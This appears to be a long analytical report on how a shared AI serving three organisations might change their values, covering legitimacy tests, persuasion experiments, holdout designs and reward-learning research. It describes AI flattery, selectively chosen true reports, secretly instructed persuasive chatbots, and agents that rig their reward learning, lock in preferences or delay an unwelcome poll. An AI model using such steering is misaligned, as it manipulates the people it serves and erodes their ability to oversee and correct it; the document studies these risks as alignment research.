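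Ammann uses "legitimacy" to mean a property of the process by which values change, whatever one thinks of the resulting values. Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks and comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it too. Ammann proposes that the key difference is self-determination. Daniel acted of his own accord and could have slowed, stopped or redirected the process at any point, whereas the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do so. Finley's case is less clear. A recommender system designed to increase its company's revenue kept showing Finley jazz videos until Finley became obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley did not set out to learn about jazz either.

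On the other side, Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of value collapse, in which explicit measures of a value narrow people's attention until they stop noticing what the measures leave out. Grade point averages, for instance, can crowd out curiosity. A negotiated target carries the same risk. An AI that optimises only for health and wildlife would have no reason to show B's members a project on endangered languages, and they might never discover that they cared about such a project.

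In the comments, one reader objected that some changes are acceptable even though Ammann's criterion counts them as illegitimate. A person crossing a hanging bridge may be safer if she cannot stop in the middle. Similarly, she might approve of a change in her values, both now and after ideal reflection, even though she could not correct its course. Ammann replied that there may be no single ideal self to consult, and that nobody knows what it would approve of. She accepted that her criterion would forbid some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, but she kept it because she thinks giving it up risks much worse outcomes.

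A second reader argued that people do not want their ultimate values to change, and that apparent changes in them are really changes in the means to fixed ends. On this view, an AI should identify a person's ultimate values and protect them permanently. But the reader conceded that real people are confused about which of their values are ultimate, and an AI that protected its own guess would block the reflection that might correct it.

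Another comment, which is harder to answer, is that powerful actors have already shaped many existing values for their own ends, for instance by stoking jingoism or teaching people to prize professional success. Ammann agreed and said that nobody can wholly escape their local ideology. A's old credence of 0.8 therefore deserves the same scrutiny as its new one. If the old credence came from a health charity's advertising, the view A's members reached after a careful argument from an AI may be more their own.

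### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn similar concerns into limits on what an AI may do. They treat a person's preferences as layers, from passing wants to lasting values, that change through interaction, including interaction with the AI. The AI should improve the person's well-being within five constraints. It may not cause too much conflict between the layers, move her preferences too far or too fast, or increase the factual errors in beliefs that shape them. She must not strongly regret the outcome when she looks back at the end. When the AI is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

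The limit on influence applies to Δ(t), the distance at time t between the preferences expected under the AI's policy and those expected under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention. Each Δ(t) must stay below a cap, and their sum must stay within a budget. Suppose A's credence would have stayed at 0.8 without the AI but falls to 0.6 with it. If the change lasts, the distance is 0.2 every year, so the sum exceeds a budget of 0.5 in the third year even if the AI never raises the subject again. The constraint would thus count a lasting change heavily, whether a good argument or a trick produced it.

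Asking a person to judge a change in her values afterwards does not protect her against a skilful manipulator, because she judges the process by the preferences it gave her. Kanwal and Tran must therefore rely on their other constraints to prevent such manipulation. They do not specify the distance measure, the baseline or the tolerances, and they say that a baseline of no intervention does not suit people whose existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Their proposal adds to the philosophical tests a way to limit influence before it happens, but it needs the same judgements about which influences are acceptable.

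### An argument, flattery and selected facts

In the first of three trial cases, the AI points out to A's members that they have always discounted animal suffering because animals cannot reason, yet would never discount an infant's suffering on that ground. None of them can answer this argument, and their credence in the health-first view falls from 0.8 to 0.6. In the second, the AI praises A's members as clear-sighted whenever they favour health and says little when they express doubts. Their credence rises from 0.8 to 1.0. In the third, the AI sends B's members only true reports, but these describe sick children in detail and never mention the suffering of wild animals. B's credence rises from 0.5 to 0.7, which would raise the money for health from 57 to 63.

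| Test | Decisive argument | Flattery | Selected true facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: do they endorse the new view? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dworkin: did the influence leave their critical faculties intact? | Yes | Probably not | Yes, but with poor material |
| Christman: would they keep the view if they knew its history? | Probably | Doubtful | Depends on whether they also see the missing reports |
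| Mele: did it avoid bypassing their judgement, and were they well informed? | Yes | Partly bypassed, though they may be able to shed it | Not well informed |
| Elster: did the new view survive a change in the options? | No option changed | No option changed | No option changed |
| Ammann: did they direct the process, and could they stop it? | Yes, if they asked for the argument | They could stop, but had little reason to | Only if they knew of other sources |

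Frankfurt's test does not separate the three cases. Christman's separates them best, but only if we are careful about what counts as knowing the history. If B's members learn only that the AI chose the reports, they may not object, since every report was true. They need to read the reports it left out. Flattery raises a similar difficulty, because people who enjoy praise tend to think they deserved it. Showing A's members how the AI answered colleagues who leaned towards wildlife would reveal more than telling them they were flattered.

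Even if a decisive argument changed A's credence, a sufficiently persuasive AI might have found an equally compelling argument for the opposite conclusion, in which case A's new credence depends on which one the AI chose to present. The principals can check this by having the AI argue the other side, as hard as it can, to a group of members who have not heard the first argument. If both groups are convinced, neither result shows much about what A's members value. If only one argument succeeds, its reasons are probably what convinced them. Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence is weakest here because, on size alone, it would treat this case and the flattery alike, since both move A's credence by 0.2.

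### Questions an assessor can answer

The assessor should be independent of all three bodies. C gains when the AI talks A down to 0.6 and loses when the AI flatters A up to 1.0, so C would be tempted to find the fall authentic and the rise not. With logs of the AI's exchanges and a few interviews, an assessor can answer these questions:

1. Who raised the subject, and did members have a practical way to stop or redirect the discussion?
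2. Can members who changed their minds explain why in their own words, and respond to an objection that the AI never mentioned?
3. Did the AI treat members who moved towards the new view differently from those who moved away?
4. What relevant material did the AI have but not show them, and do they keep the new view after reading it?
5. Did any option disappear, or appear to, before the change, and does the old view return if the option does?
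6. After reading an account of how the change came about, and spending some weeks without the AI's advice on the subject, do they still hold the new view?

The assessor or another neutral party should write the account for the last question, because an AI that slanted the original discussion could slant the account too. The survey evidence supports taking a third measurement before claiming any lasting change, and this can be done at the end of the weeks without advice. A bad answer is a reason to supply what was missing and ask again, and only repeated failure justifies treating the change as the AI's work. The first three questions can't be answered reliably without logs, so the principals need to agree on record-keeping when they sign.

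These questions stand in for things nobody can observe. Frankfurt's test depends on inner states that an assessor knows only from what people report. Christman's test requires the result of an undistorted reflection that never takes place. Mele's test requires knowing whether a value can be shed, which even its holder may not know until she tries, and Elster's requires knowing what preferences people would have had with other options. People also don't agree on a list of all the facts relevant to a moral question, so an assessor can show that a selection of facts was lopsided but not that it was complete. None of the tests measures how far A's credence would have moved anyway, so that has to be estimated separately.

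### When the principal is an organisation

It is in some ways easier to test whether a change of values is the principal's own when the principal is an organisation rather than a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on personal autonomy explains that it is hard to say how someone's own motives could bully her, because the ruler and the ruled are the same person. But when an army dictates laws to a president, there are two decision-makers, and an outsider can see which one gave way. Similarly, minutes, votes and correspondence can show whether A's board decided for itself or signed what the AI had drafted.

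An organisation's charter plays the role that second-order desires play for a person, because it sets out how the organisation may change its policies. A policy change that followed the charter has a kind of endorsement, but if members amended the charter under the same influence, the question of whether the change was the organisation's own arises again for the amendment. The principals can stop this regress by specifying, when they sign the agreement, which version of each body's procedure will count. This gives an old charter some authority over new members, who should be able to change it through a vote in which the AI takes no part.

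A fair vote does not prove that a group's change of values is its own, because the AI can manipulate voters one by one beforehand. On a board of nine, swaying two directors moves A's credence by 22 points. An assessor should therefore put the six questions to the people whose votes made the difference, and to a random sample when thousands voted.

An organisation's values can also change because its membership does, as when newcomers replace a third of A's members and its credence falls from 0.8 to 0.6. An AI that runs A's recruitment could cause that shift by aiming advertisements at people who favour wildlife. Every member would pass every individual test, yet the AI would have changed A's values by choosing who belongs to it. To catch this, the assessor has to apply Christman's question to the organisation and ask whether old and new members would accept the result if they knew how the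 AI had chosen recruits. The newcomers have an interest in saying yes, so the records should cover admissions and departures as well as what the AI told the members who stayed.

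## Estimating how much of the change the AI caused

After finding that flattery moved some of A's members, an assessor still has to estimate where A would stand if the AI had flattered nobody. Suppose A's members who use the shared AI have moved from 0.80 to 0.60, while a similar group who never had it have moved from 0.80 to 0.75. On the simplest reading, 0.05 of the fall is natural drift, which would have happened anyway, and the other 0.15 is an AI-induced shift. That reading holds only if the second group moved as all of A's members would have moved without the AI.

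### Influence compared with what

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, build this comparison into their definition of influence. They represent a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions by a parameter θ, which determines how the person would score each of the AI's possible actions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. They assume an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing at every step. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over sequences θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on that would follow under this policy. An AI influences a person if its own policy leads to a different distribution.

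The baseline is a distribution over where A's members might have ended up without the AI, such as 0.70 after a bad year for wildlife or 0.80 after an epidemic. A comparison group shows only what happened under the conditions that actually occurred that year. Under this definition, an AI also influences A's members if it keeps them at 0.80 when they would otherwise have drifted to 0.75, even though a poll would show no change.

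One goal Carroll and colleagues consider for an AI is to serve the values people would have had under the natural reward evolution. For A, the AI would then act on a credence of 0.75, whatever the members now say. B and C might want that, but the AI would need to know the baseline.

### When nobody is untouched

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each person's values change through random exploration, the pull of their neighbours' average values, learning from the surrounding society, and the pull of the assistant. The assistant's pull equals α × (M − V), where V is the person's values, M is the assistant's model of them and α is the strength of its influence. Because M lags behind V, the assistant draws people back towards what they used to value. If A's members had moved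 to 0.70 while the assistant still had them at 0.80, an α of 0.5 would pull them back up by 0.05. The model explores assumptions and does not measure anyone's values, but it gives a reason to look for changes that the AI has slowed as well as those it has caused.

Members without the AI may not be a clean baseline, because their colleagues influence them. Suppose they would have drifted to 0.78 by themselves. Their colleagues, most of whom use the AI, now average 0.63, and members move a fifth of the way towards their colleagues each year. That takes them to 0.75. Natural drift accounts for 0.02 of their fall, and the AI caused the other 0.03 through their colleagues. The AI-induced shift among users is therefore 0.18, not the 0.15 that the simple comparison gives.

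A could reduce this error by comparing whole branches that have little contact with one another. But the principals could still influence each other, since A's members may read reports that C wrote with the AI's help. Three bodies are also too few for a comparison between those with the AI and those without.

Comparing AI users with non-users will not reveal a change in values that AI causes in both groups alike. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses "performative target shift" for cases in which an AI's actions change the values against which people later judge it. He suggests that widespread use of AI might gradually make people more willing to accept AI agency, a change that could affect non-users too.

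Doing nothing can also mean several things. The AI might never have existed, might work for A but keep silent about health and wildlife, or might withdraw today. Members who stopped reading specialist journals because the AI summarised them would know less after a withdrawal than if they had never had the AI. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the inaction policy is hard to define in practice, and they advise more caution about influence where it is hardest to define.

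The three bodies therefore need to choose a baseline when they sign. The easiest baseline to test is silence on the disputed question, because A can give some members a version of the AI that doesn't discuss it but still does its other work. This test would miss any influence through that other work, such as the AI's choice of examples in a news summary.

### Designs for estimating the difference

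The most direct method is a random holdout, in which A picks some members at random who will not get the AI. Random selection makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. The method assumes that the held-out members do not use another AI at home, pick up the AI's arguments from colleagues, or drop out of the polls at a different rate from the other members.

Persuasion experiments use a short version of this design. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers randomly assigned each participant a political issue and measured their attitude on the same scale immediately before and after they encountered an AI's arguments. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had a quarter of participants talk to an AI about travel while the rest discussed policy with it. Comparing the groups isolates the effect of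 discussing policy, but not the effect of talking to an AI at all, because both groups did.

A before-and-after comparison with a control group subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, write it as

effect = (μ_AI,later − μ_AI,start) − (μ_control,later − μ_control,start)

where μ is a group's average score. For A this is (0.60 − 0.80) − (0.75 − 0.80) = −0.15. A simple before-and-after poll would have blamed the AI for the whole 0.20. The formula allows the groups to start from different levels, but it assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the AI. If A let members choose whether to use it, and those already warming to wildlife were keener to sign up, the formula would credit the AI with a change that was under way.

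An estimate of the AI's effect also depends on what the control group does. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the control group read a fixed text written by AI models, so their estimate measures the effect a conversation has beyond that of reading and leaves out any effect the two share.

With staggered access, A would give its branches the AI in waves, in random order, and compare each wave with the branches still waiting. Members may accept this more readily than a permanent holdout because every branch eventually gets the AI. The comparison assumes that the waiting branches do not change in anticipation. If the AI's effect keeps growing, A must also avoid using early branches as the baseline for later ones, since the early ones are still changing. Once the last wave has joined, A has no branches without the AI left to compare against.

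A fourth approach looks for a dose-response relationship. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Groups that made more checkable factual claims per conversation changed people's attitudes more, and the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in effect. When the researchers held an AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and its effect fell by 4.2 points on a 100-point scale. They assigned people to the restricted AI at random, so these limits caused the drop in effect. The relationship across the 13 groups is a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign the number of claims.

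For A, the dose might be hours of conversation. Suppose members with 10 hours have a credence of 0.65 and members with 20 hours have 0.55. A straight line through these points gives 0.75 at zero hours. But if each doubling of the hours lowers credence by 0.10, the same points give about 0.98 after one hour, which is implausible for people who began at 0.80. A dose-response pattern can support a finding that the AI had an effect, but fixing the baseline still requires a group with no exposure. Members also must not choose their own dose, since those who are already changing their minds may ask more questions.

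Conversation logs can be audited without a holdout. Rahman and colleagues asked participants to write advice on a dilemma after discussing it with an AI, then compared each person's text with the AI's messages to that person and with its messages to someone else about the same dilemma. The overlap in content words was 5 to 7 percentage points higher with the person's own conversation, and the advice was also closer to it in meaning. Comparing with someone else's conversation controls for resemblance that comes from the shared topic.

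An auditor who found such traces among A's members would know that they had taken something from the AI, but not whether it had changed their values, since people can borrow a phrase for a view they already held. An AI that persuades by leaving things out may also leave no such traces. In *AI and My Values (2026)*, an AI instead inferred people's values from weeks of casual conversation. The study was designed to examine how people reacted to these portraits, not to measure their accuracy, so it offers little support for using such inferences as evidence against a principal.

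Logs also create a privacy problem. *AI and My Values* deleted its logs after 30 days of collection and analysis. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts because these often contain personal data and, with the results attached, could help someone train a more persuasive AI. A's logs would be just as useful to anyone who wanted to influence A. The members might reasonably agree to let only the independent assessor read them.

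### What persuasion experiments have found

Tomašev and colleagues summarise three earlier experiments. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) showed that writing with an opinionated language model shifts people's views on policy. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that short AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found GPT-4 more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the other person.

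The much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated a UK policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses. The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, which narrowed but did not close the gap. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

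Most of this influence faded. Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated the policies again, and the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was the effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. (The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, though they had preregistered all four experiments.)

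If A's shift of 0.15 came from a single round of conversations and faded at the same rate, about 0.02 would remain after ten months. An AI that had already cut health's money to 47 would have acted on a shift that mostly didn't last. But A's members will keep talking to the AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports effects that did not fade over two weeks. Fifty-three people used a nine-point scale to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral conversation. When the persuasive chatbot argued for stricter judgements, the average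 rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings in the control condition stayed at about 5.4.

I would treat the size of these effects with caution because the sample is small, with only 26 people contributing to the stricter condition. The chatbot also pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, but extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer twice. The control ratings averaged near the middle of the scale, so they would show less of this movement. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this movement as the explanation, but a repeat with control acts that started at the same extremes would be more convincing.

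Participants rated the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so the ratings give no sign that they noticed the manipulation. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, too, people's opinions of the AI did not predict how much their values changed. A therefore can't estimate the AI's influence by asking members whether they felt it.

An AI can also influence people without changing their average view. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, randomly assigned 192 young adults who faced a major decision to imagine the future on their own or to talk to AI avatars of themselves 30 years older. People who met only the self who had taken one option moved towards that option. Those who met a self for each option also changed their minds more, but in both directions. If the shared AI moved half of A's members up by 0.2 and half down by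 0.2, A's average credence and seats would stay the same. Individual members' poll results would still show the influence.

### From single issues to values

A's credence in the health-first view is closer to a value than to an opinion about a single policy, because it affects every budget the AI will draw up. Evidence that AI shifts policy opinions is therefore only indirect evidence of how much the AI changed A's credence.

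Participants in Teng and colleagues' study judged the same acts they had discussed with the chatbot, although Teng and colleagues describe the results as changes in "core moral values". Even the chatbot's effect on a closely related judgement, how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers, was modest at first and, overall, gone after two weeks.

Rahman and colleagues come closer to measuring values. Their 200 US participants completed parts of a standard questionnaire on 19 values, such as achievement and care for others, after each of three dilemmas. For the second dilemma, 150 of them spent up to ten minutes with one of three commercial models. The models had instructions to help people think without recommending anything, and the prompt named no values. Compared with the control group, these participants shifted from social towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point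 scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

| Experiment | Measure | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Agreement with a policy, 0–100 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Teng and colleagues, stricter condition | Immorality of an act, 1–9 | 3.2 to 4.4 | 4.7 after two weeks |
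| Rahman and colleagues | Personal over social values, 1–6 | 0.31–0.43 points | Near zero one task later |

None of these experiments followed general values beyond a single session, so there is no good estimate of how years of using an AI would affect them. Rahman and colleagues found a quick recovery, but they tested only one short conversation, so their result doesn't show that values would recover after years of use. They also cite a 30-minute exercise without AI whose effect on values was still detectable four weeks later.

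A could learn more by polling its AI users and held-out members on questions the AI never discussed, such as how to divide a bequest between a hospital and a nature reserve. If the two groups differ on these too, the AI has probably shifted something general. If they differ only on the budget items the AI discussed, B and C have good reason to leave A's credence unchanged and treat the new answers as opinions about those items.

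### Discounting the AI's share

B and C contribute 0.17 to health's share of the seats, and A contributes half its credence. If the bodies decide to count only natural drift, they use 0.75 for A's credence, and health gets 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.17 = 0.545, or 54.5 seats in 100. At 0.60, it gets 47. Spending follows the seats in this example, so the attribution changes health's spending by 7.5 units of money.

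C has the most at stake. Its utility is 52.4 if the AI counts the whole change and 46.3 if it counts only the drift, so C will want to argue that A's members would have changed anyway. A is nearly indifferent, since its utility by its new values is 49.3 in the first case and 50.7 in the second.

The margin of error on the 0.75 estimate depends on how many members A holds out. Suppose each member either favours the health-first view or doesn't, and that A polled thousands of people to get the figures of 0.80 and 0.60, so those figures are precise. The 95% margin for the held-out group is then about 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / n), where n is the number of members held out.

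| Members held out | Credence without the AI | Seats for health |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 47 to 62 |
| 200 | 0.69 to 0.81 | 51.5 to 57.5 |
| 800 | 0.72 to 0.78 | 53 to 56 |

With 32 people, the data are consistent with the AI having had no effect, but also with A's members not changing at all without it. The result then depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the agreement counts a change in full unless someone shows that the AI caused part of it, health gets 47. If it counts a change only when A shows that some of it would have happened anyway, health stays at 57. With 200 people, the AI's influence is clear, but it is unclear whether A's members would have changed without it, so the first rule gives 54.5 and the second still gives 57. With 800, both rules give 54.5.

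A larger holdout reduces only the sampling error. If held-out members absorb 0.03 of the AI's influence from their colleagues, that error is as large as the sampling margin for 800 people. A board of nine directors is too small for a useful holdout, so its assessor will have to rely on logs and interviews.

The AI's share of the change can also vary over time. Suppose the held-out members continue down to 0.70 and then 0.65 in the next two years while the AI's users stay at 0.60. The AI would then have mostly brought forward a change that A was going to make anyway. Counting only the drift would give health 52 seats and then 49.5. A discount fixed in the first year would therefore be too large by the third, so the bodies need to keep the holdout running and repeat the calculation.

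### Why causing a change does not make it illegitimate

Like Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence, the comparison with the inaction policy does not distinguish sound arguments from tricks. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main reason for having an AI, as with a tutor or a therapy chatbot. Their example is Charlie, who has unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves his initial preferences would encourage those patterns. One that serves the preferences he would have developed by himself would do better, but it would not help him improve further than he would have alone.

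Natural drift needs the same scrutiny, since a charity's misleading advertisements may have caused it.

Hewitt and colleagues offer a way to compare the AI's influence with that of a deliberative poll, a process that many people already trust. In these polls, a random sample of citizens gives its views before and after reading balanced briefings, discussing the issues and questioning experts. The researchers had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six AI models, in conversations that covered 65 proposals from four earlier polls. The average changes of opinion correlated with those in the polls, but the changes among people who had talked about travel did not. An AI can therefore move people in roughly the direction that informed discussion would.

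The resemblance is incomplete, because the polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans and the AI conversations did not. Hewitt and colleagues also caution that similar results may come from quite different processes. A match is therefore a reason for some confidence in the AI, but the assessor still needs to ask how A's members changed their minds.

Accuracy is not enough either. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots (2026)*, a chatbot persuaded people less when they knew it was trying to, even though 95.7% of its claims passed an accuracy test. A could adapt this design by telling a random half of its members how the AI chooses what to show them. If those members shifted by 0.10 and the others by 0.15, then 0.05 of the others' shift would have depended on not knowing the method. This estimate might overstate the problem, because a warning can also make people dismiss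 a good argument.

If the assessor concludes that a share s of the AI-induced shift is A's own under the tests for authenticity, the bodies can use a credence of 0.75 − 0.15s, which gives health 54.5 − 7.5s seats. If s is two-thirds, health gets 49.5 seats. Nobody will be able to defend an exact value of s, but an assessor may be able to separate members who can explain the argument that convinced them from those who received mostly flattery.

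Setting s to zero for every change would be simpler, and some principals may prefer it while they have little evidence about how their AI persuades people. It becomes hard to justify over a long agreement, because more of every change will count as AI-induced as members do more of their thinking with the AI's help. A holdout of 200 people would then decide A's credence on behalf of thousands who had considered the question with better information.

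## Removing the AI's reason to steer the values it serves

Discounting the AI's share of a change corrects the seats afterwards, but it doesn't stop the AI from causing the next change. An AI whose target follows its principals' values can have a reason to change those values, even if nobody designed it to persuade. Suppose the developers train the shared AI to maximise a yearly score, the Nash product of the three bodies' utilities under the credences they hold that year. If health has a share s of the seats, the highest possible score is 100 × s^s × (1 − s)^(1−s), which is 50.5 at the original share of 0.57. If the AI convinced all three bodies completely of the health-first view, it could score 100 by spending the same budget entirely on health.

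The score rises because a one-sided target is easier to satisfy than a mixed one. The rise does not depend on the target being health, since unanimous support for wildlife would also give a score of 100.

### When the judge changes

Carroll and colleagues model this problem as a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent acting step by step, using a set of possible world states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores every step. A DR-MDP adds the person's changeable cognitive state, θ, and gives each θ its own reward function. Any of these functions can score any step, so the values a person held earlier can be used to evaluate how the AI treats them after their values change.

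Their main example is Bob, who is naturally wary of conspiracy theories. At each step the AI can expose him to them, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. In his natural state, Bob scores exposure at −100 and inaction at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores exposure at +100. Suppose the AI maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step.

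| Steps the AI plans for | Total if it always exposes Bob | Total if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

From the third step, the AI scores higher by steering Bob. By his original standards, the same three steps score −300. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and a one-way change between them. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than the best average without it, an AI that maximises current scores and plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

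Bob might try to protect himself by scoring exposure at −1,000 instead, but the later Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and this would go on forever. Carroll and colleagues doubt that scores given by different selves can be compared at all, which is also a reason to question adding them up.

They tell a second story with exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired she doesn't want to be nudged, but once she is energised she does, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. A rule that uses only the scores has to treat the two cases alike, so it can't replace the tests of whether a change is the person's own.

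### Eight ways to score the AI

Any objective for such an AI must settle whose evaluation counts at each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it rewards | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Satisfaction at the time | Makes Bob a conspiracy theorist if the AI plans three or more steps ahead |
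| Final reward | The person at the end, who scores every step | A favourable look back | Steering Bob pays from the first step, because the changed Bob also scores the step that changed him |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Carrying out the original wishes | Ignores later reflection and can lock the person in |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would probably have become without the AI | Serving values that follow natural drift | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that drift, and can still push them away from it |
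| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI must leave natural drift unchanged | Satisfaction without influence | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person at the present step, ignoring all later ones | Immediate satisfaction | Favours clickbait and handles long tasks badly |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designers treat as authoritative | Acting on that state's values throughout | Somebody must choose the state, and serving its values can move the person away from them |
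| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the person could reach | Improvements on inaction that no possible self would reject | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

The UD in the last name stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that every self the person could become expect to do at least as well as if the AI did nothing. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the AI must choose one that is Pareto-optimal across those selves. For both Bob and Diana, only inaction meets the requirement.

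The rules open to A, B and C correspond closely to entries in this table. Automatic tracking resembles the real-time objective, fixed terms resemble the initial objective, and counting only natural drift resembles the natural-shifts objective. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be useful, and that there may be no definitive answer. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

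### Fixing the target at the start

Freezing the initial values may not remove the AI's incentive to change the person. The person's later values no longer affect the AI's score, but satisfying the initial ones may require changing the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although poetry wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves Derek's initial values will encourage him to become a poet and to remain one. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and scores it at −10 per step, but the AI gives that score no weight.

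Lock-in occurs when the best way to serve a person's starting values is to keep the person from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his values, the best policy by those values is to keep exposing him to conspiracy theories. If he drifted back to his natural state by chance, the AI would steer him into them again. Relearning his values from time to time might not help, because Bob would ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues imagine a player in a variant of the cooking game *Overcooked* who cares only about delivering plates but would come to enjoy delivering onions by doing it. A robot that serves the player's initial tastes has a reason to block the way to the onions, even when delivering one would raise the team's score.

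The three bodies would face a similar problem if the AI kept the signing-day formula as its score while they could still renegotiate the split. If A's credence fell to 0.6 and the bodies then agreed on 47–53, the score would drop from 50.5 to 49.5. The AI would therefore score higher if A's members never reopened the question, and it could make that more likely by leaving certain arguments out of its briefings.

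### Planning less far ahead

If steering Bob increases the AI's reward only from the third step, an AI that plans two steps ahead will leave him alone. A shorter horizon also rules out influence that takes many steps. But it can keep the AI from accounting for the later harm of influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets more engagement today but makes users trust the recommendations less tomorrow, so an AI that plans one step ahead always chooses it, while one that plans further ahead does not. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

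No single planning horizon works for every kind of influence. A shared AI that planned one year at a time would have less reason to persuade A's members slowly, but would also be worse at restoring a wetland over twenty years. It might also in effect plan further ahead than its designers intended, since it's often hard to tell whether a system is myopic.

### Rigging what the AI learns

Another approach is to restrict how the AI learns its target. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. In its running example, a child chooses a career by asking a parent and accepts the first answer. The child can earn a reward of 10 if the answer is banking but only 1 if it is medicine, because banking's rewards are easier to obtain.

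A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the expected reward function, which is the average of the reward functions it might learn, weighted by their probability. It is uninfluenceable if what the agent learns depends only on facts about its environment that its actions may reveal but cannot alter.

| What the child believes about the parents | Type of process | Reason |
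|---|---|---|
| They will agree, on banking or on medicine | Uninfluenceable | Asking either one reveals the same fact |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Banking has a 50% chance whoever the child asks, but if the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career |
| The mother will say banking and the father medicine | Riggable | The child picks the career by picking the parent |

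Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse holds only in a weaker sense. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function, and therefore the same optimal behaviour.

Unriggability alone does not remove an agent's reason to steer its goal. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play chess as white or black depending on a coin toss, and whose goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it may reverse the goal so that it tries to lose. Either way, there is a one-half chance that its goal will be a win for white, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent does better by reversing the goal.

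Riggable processes can lead to worse behaviour. Suppose the mother will say banking, the father will say medicine, and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child will still ask her, because 10 − 1 from banking is more than the 1 available from medicine, even though asking the father is better for both a future banker and a future doctor.

In a simulation on a small grid, an agent could ask a parent whether to be a banker or a doctor, or it could go straight to some money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduced its reward by 0.1. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned to avoid them and take the money while still undecided. It valued this result at 4.9, but the result was worth −0.1 under the doctor's reward function, which it would have learned by asking. A shared AI could similarly delay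 a poll that it expected to produce an awkward credence.

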